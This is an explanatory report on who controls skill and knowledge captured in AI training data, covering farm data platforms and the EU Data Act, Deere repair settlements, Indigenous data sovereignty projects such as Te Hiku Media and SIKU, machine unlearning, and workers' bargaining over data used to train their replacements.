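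One grower, who had owned crop sensors for years without trusting them, decided after the trial to use them across the farm. Another was shocked by how much nitrogen he was using for each bushel of grain and concluded that he already had enough fertiliser for the next year. A third cut his rate by nearly 100 kg per hectare without losing yield. More than half of the growers kept using the tool they had tested. These results are encouraging, but the growers were volunteers, and nobody tested whether they could now choose a better rate without the tool.

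In *Surveillance agriculture and peasant autonomy*, Stone (2022) thinks digital advice probably poses no new threat to the independence of industrialised farmers, many of whom have for decades paid outsiders to make decisions for them. He worries more about smallholders, who learn by watching and discussing one another's fields. One service in Odisha, India, sent 1.3 million farmers up to 24 messages a week, tailored to details such as their location, crops and irrigation. Neighbours who receive different instructions may find it harder to compare results, especially if none of them knows why the instructions differ.

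Advice can also benefit whoever gives it. Stone reports that farmers in a Bayer-supported project in Bangladesh became more likely to use Bayer's products and recommend them to others. He views services that connect farmers without deciding for them more favourably, such as platforms for videos that farmers make themselves. His argument about smallholders was partly a forecast, and he acknowledged that little research had yet been done on the effects.

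### Contracts and the US farm data principles

Who controls the records partly determines whether a farmer can check advice or switch to another company. In the United States, contracts mainly decide who has that control. Ruder (2024), in *The ‘terms and conditions’ of surveillance capitalism*, analysed the data policies of farm platforms and concluded that the policies create an "illusion of data ownership" that protects the companies' valuable pooled data. A company can call the farmer the owner of her data and still reserve broad rights to use it. Tech Policy Press' *Claiming Rights, Making Humans* quotes terms of service that grant a company "unlimited, worldwide, perpetual, royalty free and transferable rights" in what users supply.

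In 2014, American farm organisations and companies, including Deere and the developer of FieldView, agreed on the voluntary Privacy and Security Principles for Farm Data. Under these principles, farmers own the information generated on their farms, and companies should explain what they collect, obtain consent by contract and let farmers retrieve their data for use elsewhere. But the right to retrieve data does not cover data that a company has made anonymous or pooled so that nobody can trace it to one farm, which is the kind of data a model learns from when it learns from many farms.

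### The EU Data Act

European farmers have had stronger rights since 12 September 2025, when the EU Data Act began to apply. Users of connected products, including tractors and combines, can obtain free of charge the data their machines generate. They can also have the manufacturer send the data to another company, such as a rival advice service, but that company may not use it to develop a competing machine.

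The manufacturer needs a contract with the farmer who uses the machine before it can use non-personal data from it. It may not use the data to gain insights into her finances or production methods in a way that could undermine her position in her market. This comes close to protecting her know-how, but it doesn't give her a share in what a model learns. A farmer who needs the machine may also have little power to refuse the contract.

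The Act covers raw readings and data that software has processed just enough to make them understandable, such as a speed or a flow rate. Its recitals, which guide how courts read it, exclude information that a company derives through further investment, particularly with complex proprietary algorithms. The farmer should be able to get her combine's readings of grain flow and position, but a model's estimate of how her field responds to nitrogen probably falls outside the Act.

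### The Deere repair settlements

The legal dispute between Deere and American farmers concerns a different kind of know-how, the ability to find and fix faults. Farmers complained that Deere withheld software needed for repairs and so forced them to use authorised dealers. Even a skilled mechanic gets no practice at diagnosing modern machines if she can't run the diagnostic software.

Deere agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million to settle a class action over repairs. Judge Iain Johnston preliminarily approved the agreement on 18 May, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right-to-Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*. Deere must also make digital tools for maintenance, diagnosis and repair widely available. DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026) reports that this access must begin by 31 December 2026 and last ten years, and that an expert in the case estimated the overcharges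 at $190–387.3 million.

The payments may be small. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a guide from a farmers' advocacy group, lists up to $45 million in lawyers' fees and up to $6 million in expenses. That could leave $48 million, before administration costs, for a class of more than 200,000, or less than $240 each if everyone claimed. Farmers have until 31 December to file, and each payment depends on hours of dealer labour, not on what the farmer paid for parts.

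In July, Deere settled a second case, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states had brought in January 2025. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, reports that the order requires Deere to offer diagnostic and repair tools to owners and independent shops, and bars its dealers from retaliating against those who use them. Deere, which had called the lawsuit baseless, will pay the states $1 million and accept ten years of oversight. The order still needed Judge Johnston's approval when the parties announced it. Advocates welcomed the settlement, but Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, notes that it raised questions about why the government had not gone to trial.

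Both settlements should make it easier for farmers and local mechanics to practise repairs, but they concern tools for machines and don't change who controls a model trained on field data.

### Getting back data and getting back what a model learned

If the maize farmer leaves her platform after ten years and exports all her planting, fertiliser and yield maps, she can show them to a new adviser or load them into another service. If she also kept test strips, someone could use those to estimate how her own fields respond to nitrogen.

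The old company still has its model. Deleting her files would not remove their influence from the weights, and retraining without one farm among thousands would probably produce nearly the same model. A copy of the weights would be little help to her, because she couldn't read them and would need the company's other data and software to run them. She would get more use from a readable estimate for each part of her land, such as 150 kg here and 100 kg there, with the evidence behind it and a warning where that evidence is weak. A contract could require this, but neither the American principles nor the Data Act clearly requires it.

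Farmers can also pool their results outside a commercial platform. The Nebraska researchers are building a shared dataset from trials across the state and planned to release their software to the public. The university's extension service, which advises farmers, publishes results every year, so growers outside the project can read what happened when others changed their nitrogen rates.

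## Can Indigenous and local ecological knowledge enter AI datasets and stay under its holders' control?

Indigenous and local ecological knowledge can enter AI datasets and stay under its holders' control, but so far this has worked mainly where a community or its own organisation keeps the recordings and any model trained on them. Once outsiders have a copy, the community usually depends on their goodwill. Visiting researchers made many of the records of Indigenous peoples and took them home, whereas a maize farmer makes her own records and can export them.

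### Reading sea ice

Indigenous and local ecological knowledge is what people learn by living from the land, water, plants and animals around them, often over many generations. Its holders need not be Indigenous. *What AI Cannot Know* (Heeg and Kadir, 2026) describes a farmer in Ontario whose uncle taught him to squeeze a handful of soil in April. If it held its shape, the field was too wet to plant, even though the surface looked dry.

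Inuit hunters have to judge whether sea ice will hold them. Smithsonian Magazine's *This App Lets Inuit Combine Traditional Knowledge With Scientific Data* shows a hunter about to test the ice with a harpoon near Sanikiluaq, a community on islands in Hudson Bay. He can learn something from how far the point goes in and how the ice sounds, but he also has to know the channels where currents keep the ice thin all winter. Inuktitut, his language, has separate words for new ice (*sikuliaq*) and the edge where fixed ice meets open water (*sinaaq*), and young hunters learn these words as they learn to see the difference.

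Permission also matters when Indigenous knowledge enters AI datasets. *Decolonizing technosignatures*, a 2026 paper on Indigenous science, explains that many Indigenous peoples regard knowledge as relational, meaning that people are responsible for what they learn and that the knowledge depends partly on who made the observation. It also warns that ways of knowing differ between nations. According to Heeg and Kadir, protocols govern who may know something, how they may share it and when others may use it. Much of this is what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

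The Arctic is also warming nearly four times faster than the rest of the world, which makes it harder to pass on knowledge based on stable ice and seasons (Canadian Space Agency, 2025). Someone who relies on a 1990 recording that describes a channel as safe by December could now die crossing it.

### How it gets into datasets

Much Indigenous and local ecological knowledge reaches models through text and audio that developers collect from the web, including anthropologists' accounts, museum transcripts and old broadcasts. The people quoted may have agreed to talk to one researcher decades before anyone trained a language model. Books based on such interviews usually list the researcher as the author, so a developer who wanted the speakers' permission might not know whom to ask.

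Biodiversity databases are another source, such as the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which pools records from museums, surveys and amateur naturalists. If a hunter's sighting of eider ducks ends up there, the record will show the species, coordinates and date, but probably not why he looked in that spot or whether his community wanted outsiders to know about it.

Some researchers are trying to bring in published knowledge more carefully. For *IKTRACE* (2026), Azin, Caudill and colleagues worked with Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic to define nine areas of knowledge, such as food, governance and land. Their software then searched 417 public papers and reports for passages on these subjects. An expert who works closely with Indigenous communities accepted about 95% of the names and terms they checked. Sorting whole passages was harder. Three experts judged 82 of 105 passages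 useful for communities, but only 68 were in the right category.

The researchers also found cases where a language model had invented relationships or attributed them to the wrong source. Inuit community members have not yet checked the results, and an expert's confirmation that a passage is about hunting does not mean that hunters have consented to its use. The researchers therefore plan to let community members assess the material before using it in a chatbot.

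### Without the season, the place or the teller

A true statement can become bad advice when someone applies it in the wrong place. *The TripleA Principle* (2026) gives the example of large mangrove-planting projects that failed repeatedly. Planting seedlings can restore a mangrove forest, but the projects did not check whether each site was suitable. People made that mistake without AI, and a model that has learned the general rule without the local conditions can repeat it.

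*Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medical language models could match herbal remedies to places, using more than 100 remedies collected from ten African countries. Each question gave a patient's country and illness and asked for the most suitable traditional herb, with two herbs and two Western medicines as the choices. The five models picked the right herb 48–52% of the time and the wrong one 37–49%. When they picked a herb, they were right in 50–58% of cases, while guessing between the two herbs would score 50%. The question had already told the models to choose a herb, so these scores show little knowledge of which herb people in that country use for that illness.

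The models had 7 to 70 billion weights, and today's largest ones may do better. But the test itself left out much of what a healer knows. Its dataset came from English-language research papers and listed each plant's name, country, use and useful parts, but not when to gather it or who may prepare it. It also treated each country as a single culture, though Yoruba and Hausa remedies differ within Nigeria.

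Common tests give developers little reason to fix such gaps. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that each have only one accepted answer. Almost a third ask for a date, and these did worst on the paper's measure of cultural responsiveness. Someone who lives by a river might say that the geese come when the ice breaks up. This is useful to a hunter, but the ice breaks up on a different date each year, so the statement could not be a correct answer on such a test.

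Models also mix up whose knowledge they reproduce. AIhub (2025) describes an image generator that put a traditional Papuan headdress on a man meant to be an Australian First Nations elder. Training images are often not labelled with the language group an object comes from, so the model blends objects from different groups. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports that models also mistranslate Hawaiian stories and leave out the ʻokina, the letter for a catch in the throat. Without it, *moʻa* (cooked) becomes *moa* (chicken).

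Some knowledge is only for people of a certain gender, age or ceremonial rank. The University of Western Australia's *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* says that general-purpose AI has no concept of such restrictions, although a current chatbot can explain them and may follow them if someone spells them out. But if a restricted story entered its training data without a label, the chatbot has no basis for withholding it from the person asking. CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) reports that AI-generated "elders' teachings" are now circulating online. A learner may not be able to tell that these did not come from an elder.

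### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster and technology organisation that belongs to five Māori iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. It built software that transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language. Its archive holds thirty years of recordings of elders talking about mountains, rivers, medicine and navigation. Krug reports in *How a Māori Radio Station Became an AI Pioneer* that the recordings cover why people take bark from a tree that faces the sun. The software can turn the recordings into text that people can search and that a company could use to train a language model, though the software itself does not contain the elders' knowledge. Transcription makes the archive more useful to Māori, but also more attractive to drug companies.

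Te Hiku needed recorded speech to train its model. Keoni Mahelona, who leads its technology work, met groups of elders to explain how such models work and to obtain the community's consent. According to Tanglao (2025), 2,500 people then recorded 300 hours of speech in ten days, partly because canoe-racing teams competed to record the most phrases. The recordings produced 200,000 labelled snippets. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) reports that Te Hiku also had about 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio. The finished model transcribes te reo with 92% accuracy, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* (Lee), an article published by Nvidia, the chipmaker whose software Te Hiku used.

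Companies offered to buy the recordings, and Te Hiku refused. It trains its models on its own computers in the far north. Outside developers can send it audio and get back a transcript, but they don't receive the recordings or the model weights. They must accept its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. Kukutai (2024) notes that the licence forbids using the service for surveillance, for tracking people or for building collections of Māori language data. Without the last ban, a rival could use the transcripts to train its own model. People who contributed recordings still own them, according to The Spinoff.

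A licence binds only those who agree to it. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that the training data included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in their ten days. Te Hiku's staff responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), asking "who gave them the right to create a derived work from that data" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Te Hiku kept control of its own recordings and model but could not stop another company from training on Māori speech already online.

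### SIKU's hunting and ice reports

SIKU, named after the Inuktitut word for sea ice, is an app on which hunters and other land users post wildlife sightings, ice conditions and routes. The Arctic Eider Society, an Indigenous-led charity, created it with Sanikiluaq and four other communities. Before SIKU, many of its users posted this information on Facebook.

Each SIKU post belongs to the user who made it. SIKU's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* explains that users can keep a post private, share it with a project or let other users see it, and can hide its location. Users who join a research project first accept its agreement, then confirm each post they want to share. The project receives a non-exclusive licence, so users keep their rights. Other users can read public posts for safety or learning, but they may not export them or use them elsewhere. SIKU stores all data in Canada and lets users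 download their own.

This gives an individual hunter finer control than Te Hiku's licence gives an individual speaker. But one person's post may reveal a hunting ground that a whole community uses. Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computing researcher, told The Spinoff that information about a family or tribe is "inherently collective" and that individual ownership of data is a Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea. SIKU partly addresses this by requiring projects to get community approval where local rules require it. It is also working on ways for people to pass control of their posts to descendants or community organisations.

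Neither system can enforce its rules once data have left it. For example, a hunter can hide a post but cannot remove it from a report that a project has already published.

### Principles, labels and a treaty

Communities and governments have written several sets of rules for Indigenous data, most of which have no legal force of their own.

| Instrument | What it calls for | Force |
|---|---|---|
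| CARE principles (Global Indigenous Data Alliance, 2019) | Collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics | Voluntary |
| OCAP principles (First Nations in Canada, 1998) | First Nations' ownership, control, access and possession of their data | Voluntary unless a contract or research rule includes them |
| Traditional Knowledge labels (Local Contexts) | Respect for a community's own rules about a particular item | Information only |
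| WIPO treaty (2024) | Disclosure of traditional knowledge behind a patent application | Not yet in force |

CARE was a response to an earlier set of principles, FAIR, which aimed to make data easy to find, access, combine and reuse but did not address who should have power over them. OCAP is stricter than CARE about where data are kept, because its principle of possession means that First Nations hold the data themselves or choose who does. OCAP covers only First Nations; Inuit organisations have their own research strategy.

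Principles become binding when somebody writes them into a contract or makes them a condition of access. For example, researchers need a licence from the Nunavut Research Institute to work in Nunavut, and Azin and colleagues obtained one. In New Zealand, Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* offers contract terms under which Māori keep exclusive ownership of their maps and knowledge. Communities must negotiate such terms case by case, whereas the EU Data Act gives farmers some rights automatically.

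Traditional Knowledge labels attach a community's rules to individual items in a catalogue. Local Contexts, a non-profit, provides standard labels that communities can reword. One is for material that people should use only at a certain time of year, and another is for material meant for women. The Passamaquoddy Tribe in Maine added labels to the Library of Congress's catalogue entries for 1890 wax-cylinder recordings of its songs and stories, including one that marks the recordings as not for sale. Labels could help a developer leave such items out of a dataset, but only if the program collecting the data reads them and the developer chooses to comply.

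Members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, adopted the treaty on 24 May 2024. It requires patent applicants to say which people supplied the traditional knowledge an invention is based on. It will take effect three months after 15 parties join. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* lists Malawi (December 2024), Uganda (July 2025), Albania (March 2026) and Peru (July 2026) as parties. ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026) calls the United States a staunch opponent and finds no strong interest yet among industrialised countries. In September, Brazil's ambassador to the World Trade Organization was still stressing the need for ratifications, according to the WHO (2026).

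Even in force, the treaty would not restrict the training of models, and it might miss some inventions that come from them. Margo Bagley, a law professor at Emory University, told the same WHO event that AI could speed up drug discovery from traditional medicine but make it harder to trace what knowledge holders contributed. An applicant whose model suggested a plant compound may not know that the suggestion began with a healer's remedy, and the treaty lets applicants declare that they don't know the source.

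### Withdrawing consent after training

Suppose one of Te Hiku's 2,500 speakers asks it to remove her voice. Each speaker contributed an average of 80 of the 200,000 snippets. Te Hiku could delete her files in seconds but, as with the maize farmer's records, that would not undo their effect on the weights of a model already trained on them.

Retraining from scratch without her snippets would remove their influence, and Te Hiku has the data and computers to do that. Retraining a large language model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and no developer will do it every time someone changes her mind. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy techniques, divides them into exact methods, which remove the influence completely, and approximate ones, which only reduce it.

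Exact methods usually split the data in advance. Te Hiku could divide its snippets into 20 groups of 10,000, train a separate small model on each and combine their answers. If all the speaker's snippets were in one group, Te Hiku would have to retrain only that group's model, on 9,920 snippets instead of 199,920. But each small model would learn from a twentieth of the speech and would probably make more mistakes, a serious drawback for a language with few recordings. This method also can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

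Approximate methods adjust the existing weights. *PURGE* (2026) describes one that removes a whole class of training data. Afterwards, an attacker did no better than chance at guessing whether particular examples had been in the training data. However, the paper acknowledges that such methods lack the formal guarantee that regulators may require. *Memory Undone* (2026) adds that traces of the removed data can survive in patterns the model learned or in other products made with the model. Whisper's weights are free to download, so even if OpenAI released a new version with the Māori speech removed, older copies would remain on other people's computers.

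Knowledge is harder to withdraw than a recording. If an elder asks a company to remove her remedy after ten websites have repeated it, deleting her interview will change almost nothing. Azin and colleagues report that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in North America, once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it without permission. Deleting those files would keep them out of future models but would not change models already trained on them.

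Developers could make later requests easier to meet. *Ready2Unlearn* (2025) proposes preparing a model during training to forget data that people are likely to withdraw. The developer has to know which data those are, so someone would have to record each item's source and conditions from the start.

### Recording and refusing

Some Indigenous organisations want to record more of their knowledge. The main priorities for Azin and colleagues' Inuit partners included preserving Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect, and properly crediting elders who coin new words. Lucassie Arragutainaq, a co-founder of the Arctic Eider Society, told The Narwhal that northerners can now document what they know "in a way that [other] people will understand". Officials and companies had often dismissed oral knowledge and relied on short, irregular studies instead. According to SIKU, communities are more likely to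 lose data to outdated technology than to a foreign attack.

Others object to giving outsiders access. "Data is like our land and natural resources," the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru told the New Straits Times (2023). Te Hiku Media argues in its *Kaitiakitanga License* that by simply opening up its tools and data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". An Indigenous participant in an Australian study by the ADM+S Centre said AI has "no accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility".

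These positions are closer than they look, because they differ mainly over who holds the copies of the recorded knowledge and decides how to use them. Te Hiku refuses to sell its archive but has recorded and digitised far more Māori speech than most organisations. In *Redefining technology for indigenous languages*, Fernández Sabido and Peniche Sabido (2025) favour including Indigenous knowledge in large language models, but only through a participatory process. They found that technology brought in from outside often harms the languages it is meant to help, while technology built within communities can become a powerful means of expression.

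The choice is harder for knowledge that a community has never allowed anyone to record. Nobody can recover it after its last holder dies, or reliably take it back after a company trains a model on it. A recording that only the community can open avoids both dangers and lets the next generation decide whether to train a model on it. But this requires secure storage and money for decades, and it doesn't help people whose rules forbid any recording. They may reasonably prefer losing the knowledge to breaking those rules.

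Young Inuit cannot learn to hunt from recordings alone, either. They still have to practice with an experienced hunter to learn how the ice feels under a harpoon, and compare an elder's recorded advice about a channel with what other hunters saw there that morning.

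## What claim do workers have on skill captured from them?

Employees have few legal rights over skill that an employer captures from records of their work, at least in the United States. They seldom own those records, whereas hunters who post ice reports on SIKU own their posts. What employees get in return for their skill depends mostly on bargaining, and they bargain best while the employer still needs their help to train the model.

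### From stopwatches to recordings

Employers were trying to collect workers' know-how long before they had computers. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor wrote that workers held a "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge", and he wanted managers to gather it. As the columnist Sarah O'Connor recounts in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), Taylor sent managers on to the factory floor with stopwatches and notebooks to time every stage of every job. They then told each worker what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take.

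Workers hated losing their discretion, and some went on strike. Moulders at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out in August 1911 over being timed at work, and in 1915 Congress barred the army from paying for stopwatch studies in its arsenals.

Taylor offered workers something in exchange, since he expected higher output to make both them and their employers better off. In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa (2025) fears that employers using AI will abandon this goal of shared benefit. She uses "captured capital" to mean data that firms pressure workers into giving up and then use to automate their jobs. She argues that consumers often get lower prices or better service in return for their data, while workers are paid only for their labour.

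Taylor's managers could write down only what an observer noticed and could describe. Later machines could copy some skills without a description, such as early machine tools that replayed an operator's movements from punched cards or tape (Wu and Sundararajan, *Incentives for Digital Twins*, 2025). A learned model can also respond to situations that differ somewhat from the recorded ones. But the result is harder to dispute, because a model's weights contain nothing like the number on Taylor's instruction card, which a worker could point to if she thought the time for a job was unfair.

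Recording is also cheap, and companies already do much of it for other reasons. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of US firms said they monitored their workers in some way. Three-quarters collected data with monitoring tools, and 90% of those firms gave workers no way to opt out. A company can decide years later to train a model on the data it has stored.

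O'Connor thinks experienced staff have more leverage than they might expect, because employers still need their consent and active help to train systems on work that is hard to codify. That is true when a company needs fresh judgements, as Bridgewater did from its investors. It is less true of call recordings and keystrokes, which a company can collect while people do their jobs.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

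In April 2026, Meta told staff that it would record how they used their computers. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that the programme logged the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of employees in the United States and took occasional screenshots.

Meta said its models were good at research and coding but lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. It argued that if it was to build agents that use computers on people's behalf, the models needed "real examples of how people actually use them". In *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, Toohey (2026) also quotes the company's assurance that it would not use the data for anything else.

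Meta employees could not opt out of the programme at first. More than 1,500 had signed a petition against it by early June, and the number later passed 1,800. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), they worried that the software would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that could replace them.

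In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. The petitioners still wanted the company to scrap the programme.

Meta suspended the programme on 22 June for a different reason, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data, which reportedly included private conversations and performance records. A spokesperson said there was no sign so far that employees had accessed it improperly, according to TechNews' *Meta 追蹤員工計畫驚傳內洩隱私資料，緊急關閉並展開調查* (2026). In mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

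Meta mostly wanted examples of ordinary computer use, which almost any employee could have provided, so an individual who refused would have had little to bargain with. This does not apply to the screenshots, because they can show what a skilled engineer looked at before making a decision. Employees worried both about their passwords and about training their replacements. Better security and a pause button may ease the first worry, but not the second.

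### Paid trainers and reluctant employees

Some people take paid work helping to train models. Ajunwa cites a Time report that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling offensive text used in training ChatGPT. Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers in their own fields, usually for much higher pay. All these people know that they are producing training data, but employees whose company records their calls may not know that they are doing so.

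In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed each one of two short videos. Both videos described tasks that AI could do at work, such as helping with difficult customers and making slides, but only one explained that companies could train these systems on recordings of employees doing the same tasks. The researchers then asked participants how willing they were to demonstrate their skills on camera, document their work, accept more monitoring and share work-related messages or AI prompts from private accounts.

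Participants who had seen the explanation scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance. Employees seem to have plenty to withhold, since more than 80% of participants said they had expertise their employer had not documented, in areas such as dealing with clients.

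A later version of the study put money at stake instead of only asking people whether they would refuse. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 971 Prolific participants could earn a $10 bonus by sharing survey answers they had already given. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. This is stronger evidence than stated intentions that awareness changes behaviour. However, survey answers differ from job expertise, and someone who refuses her employer may risk much more than $10.

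Some workers go further than withholding. In a survey reported in Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), sabotage included deliberately poor work, refusing to use mandatory tools and pasting company information into unapproved ones. Of those who admitted to it, 30%, or roughly one in ten of all workers surveyed, said their main reason was fear of losing their job to AI.

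### When finishing the training ends the job

The conflict is most direct when a worker loses her job once she has trained an AI system to do it, a case Joshua Gans and Peter Landry modelled in an October 2026 working paper. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers*, explains that she can cooperate, hold back or obstruct the training while continuing her normal work. The employer might threaten to dismiss her for holding back, but it would then lose the help it needs to finish the training. It therefore has to offer her more, and if it can offer only wages, it may accept slower training.

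In the model, a bonus on completion removes the worker's incentive to delay the AI system. The bonus has to equal her rent without AI, meaning how much more her job is worth to her than her next best option. Suppose a claims assessor expects to stay for several years, which is worth $60,000 more to her than leaving. If she will receive $60,000 when the system is ready, she no longer gains by delaying it.

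The promise has to be credible, because the employer no longer needs her once the system works. A written contract is therefore worth more to her than a manager's assurance, and it should define when the training is complete. The model doesn't show how often real employees delay training, and many AI systems take over only part of a job.

### When it pays to train a twin

Wu and Sundararajan consider a worker who can train an "AI twin" to imitate her way of working and then use it herself. Her manager sees whether the result is good, but not how hard she tried, so he pays a bonus for good results. The bonus has to be just large enough to make the effort worthwhile:

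bonus = cost of effort ÷ (chance of success with effort − chance without effort)

Suppose making an effort is as bad for a worker as losing 10, and raises the chance of a good result from 30% to 80%. The bonus is 10 divided by the 0.5 increase in that chance, or 20. If she makes the effort, she receives 0.8 × 20 = 16 on average, which leaves her 6 after subtracting the 10 for her effort.

She then trains a twin that succeeds 50% of the time alone and 90% of the time with her. The manager can now infer less about her effort from a good result, so he has to raise the bonus to 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25, to keep her trying. That leaves her with 12.5. But if the training mostly improves what they do together, so that the twin succeeds 35% of the time alone and 95% with her, she is left with only 5.8. She would be better off without this twin, although it makes the pair more productive.

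Even the first twin can replace the worker when little depends on the result. With that twin, the manager pays her 22.5 on average to raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If a good result is worth 100 more than a bad one, her effort adds 40 on average, so he keeps paying for it. If it is worth only 50 more, her effort adds 20, so he lets the twin work alone. Before she trained the twin, he would have kept her in both cases.

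A worker who thinks only about the present may train the twin anyway because it makes today's work easier. Wu and Sundararajan find that she is most likely to lose her job this way when training brings the largest immediate gains. They assume that training the twin takes none of her time and that she cares only about pay and effort, so their model leaves out pride in the work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar trap for senior professionals, the "Codifier's Curse". As machines do more of the work, experts spend more time specifying what they want and checking the results. For example, if a law firm saves a partner's corrections to a model's drafts, it gains examples of her judgement to train on. Each expert may have good reasons to do this work, but together they produce the data that trains their replacements. This is a theoretical prediction,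 and replacement may happen slowly because a correction shows what the expert changed but often not why.

### One worker's records and another's wage

Cullen and colleagues use a model of their own to ask who should control the records. A firm and its workers negotiate pay in two periods, and the firm can train an AI on records from the first period for use in the second. The AI allows the firm to produce something even if a post stays empty, which weakens the workers' position:

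second-period wage = bargaining share × (worker's output − AI's output)

If the AI produces more than the worker, her wage in the model is zero.

Suppose two equally skilled workers each produce 100, and each can bargain for half of what she adds. Without AI, each earns 50. If the firm has an AI that can produce 60 in place of either worker, each adds only 40 and earns 20. A worker might protect her later wage by hiding some of what she knows before the AI is trained. But if the AI can learn everything it needs from either worker, hiding helps only if both do it. Hiding knowledge also reduces what the firm produces during that period. The loss can be so large that the firm would have done better to promise not to train on its workers' records.

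About 70% of the participants who had learned about AI training liked the idea of letting each worker sell her own data. In the model, allowing these sales removes the reason for hiding knowledge but may not raise pay, because a worker who refuses to sell has no leverage if the firm can buy the same knowledge from her colleague. The table applies the model to the two workers, first with an AI that produces 60 in each post and then with one that produces 120.

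| Who controls the records | Wage each, AI produces 60 | Wage each, AI produces 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 20 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 20 | 0 |
| Both workers jointly | 50 | 60 |

When workers bargain jointly, a firm that fails to reach a deal can't use any worker's records. It therefore has to share the gain from the better AI, but it still earns more than it would without a deal.

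The researchers found weak evidence of the same competition among survey participants, whom they asked to name a price for a 100-minute survey that would help train an AI. Participants who had learned about AI training wanted about $13 more than the others, but only about $4 more when reminded that the researchers could buy someone else's answers instead. These estimates are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

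Joint control would be harder in practice than in the model, which leaves out disagreements among workers. The best performer may object to an equal split, and former employees or staff at another firm may sell similar knowledge outside the agreement.

### What the law covers

Copyright does little for most employees. Under the American doctrine of "work for hire", an employer owns the reports, designs and other material that employees create as part of their jobs. Cullen and colleagues point out that lawmakers had finished products in mind, not logs of how someone made them. US law generally gives employees no explicit right to those logs either, so employers can largely set the terms in the employment contract.

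Courts in the United States and England generally let people take general skill and experience from one job to the next, but not trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because a company keeps it secret. A pump operator who changes employers can still listen for knocking in a pump, but she can't take a confidential list of valve settings. This rule protects her freedom to work elsewhere, but it doesn't stop her old employer from keeping a model trained on her logs and using her skill without employing her. The company may even treat that model as its own trade secret.

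Data protection law gives some workers more control. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers employees, who can request a copy of their personal data and sometimes object to how an employer uses it. Employers there can seldom rely on consent, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their boss. Many American state privacy laws exclude employment data, though California's has covered it since 2023. These laws can help an employee find out what a company has recorded about her, but they don't entitle her to a share of the money it makes from a model.

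### The employer's case

Employers can reply that they already paid for the work. Many also paid for the training, the equipment and the mistakes through which an employee learned. Her colleagues taught her part of what she knows, so it is hard to say how much of the skill is hers alone.

Sharing skill through a model can also help other workers. The call-centre assistant, trained partly on top performers' chats, helped the newest agents most. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives another example, a tool made by the electrical company Schneider Electric and trained on engineers' maintenance reports. It drafts new reports for engineers to check and correct, and has reportedly halved the time they take to write one.

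Customers and newcomers may gain even when experienced workers lose. With ride-hailing apps, drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy. Passengers benefited, and many people got work that had been closed to them, but established drivers faced much more competition.

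The argument from payment is weaker for old recordings. A call-centre agent who accepted recording for "quality assurance" in 2015 agreed to her wage without knowing that the calls could train a model. New employees can at least ask for more, and in Cullen and colleagues' model, those with especially valuable records may start on higher pay.

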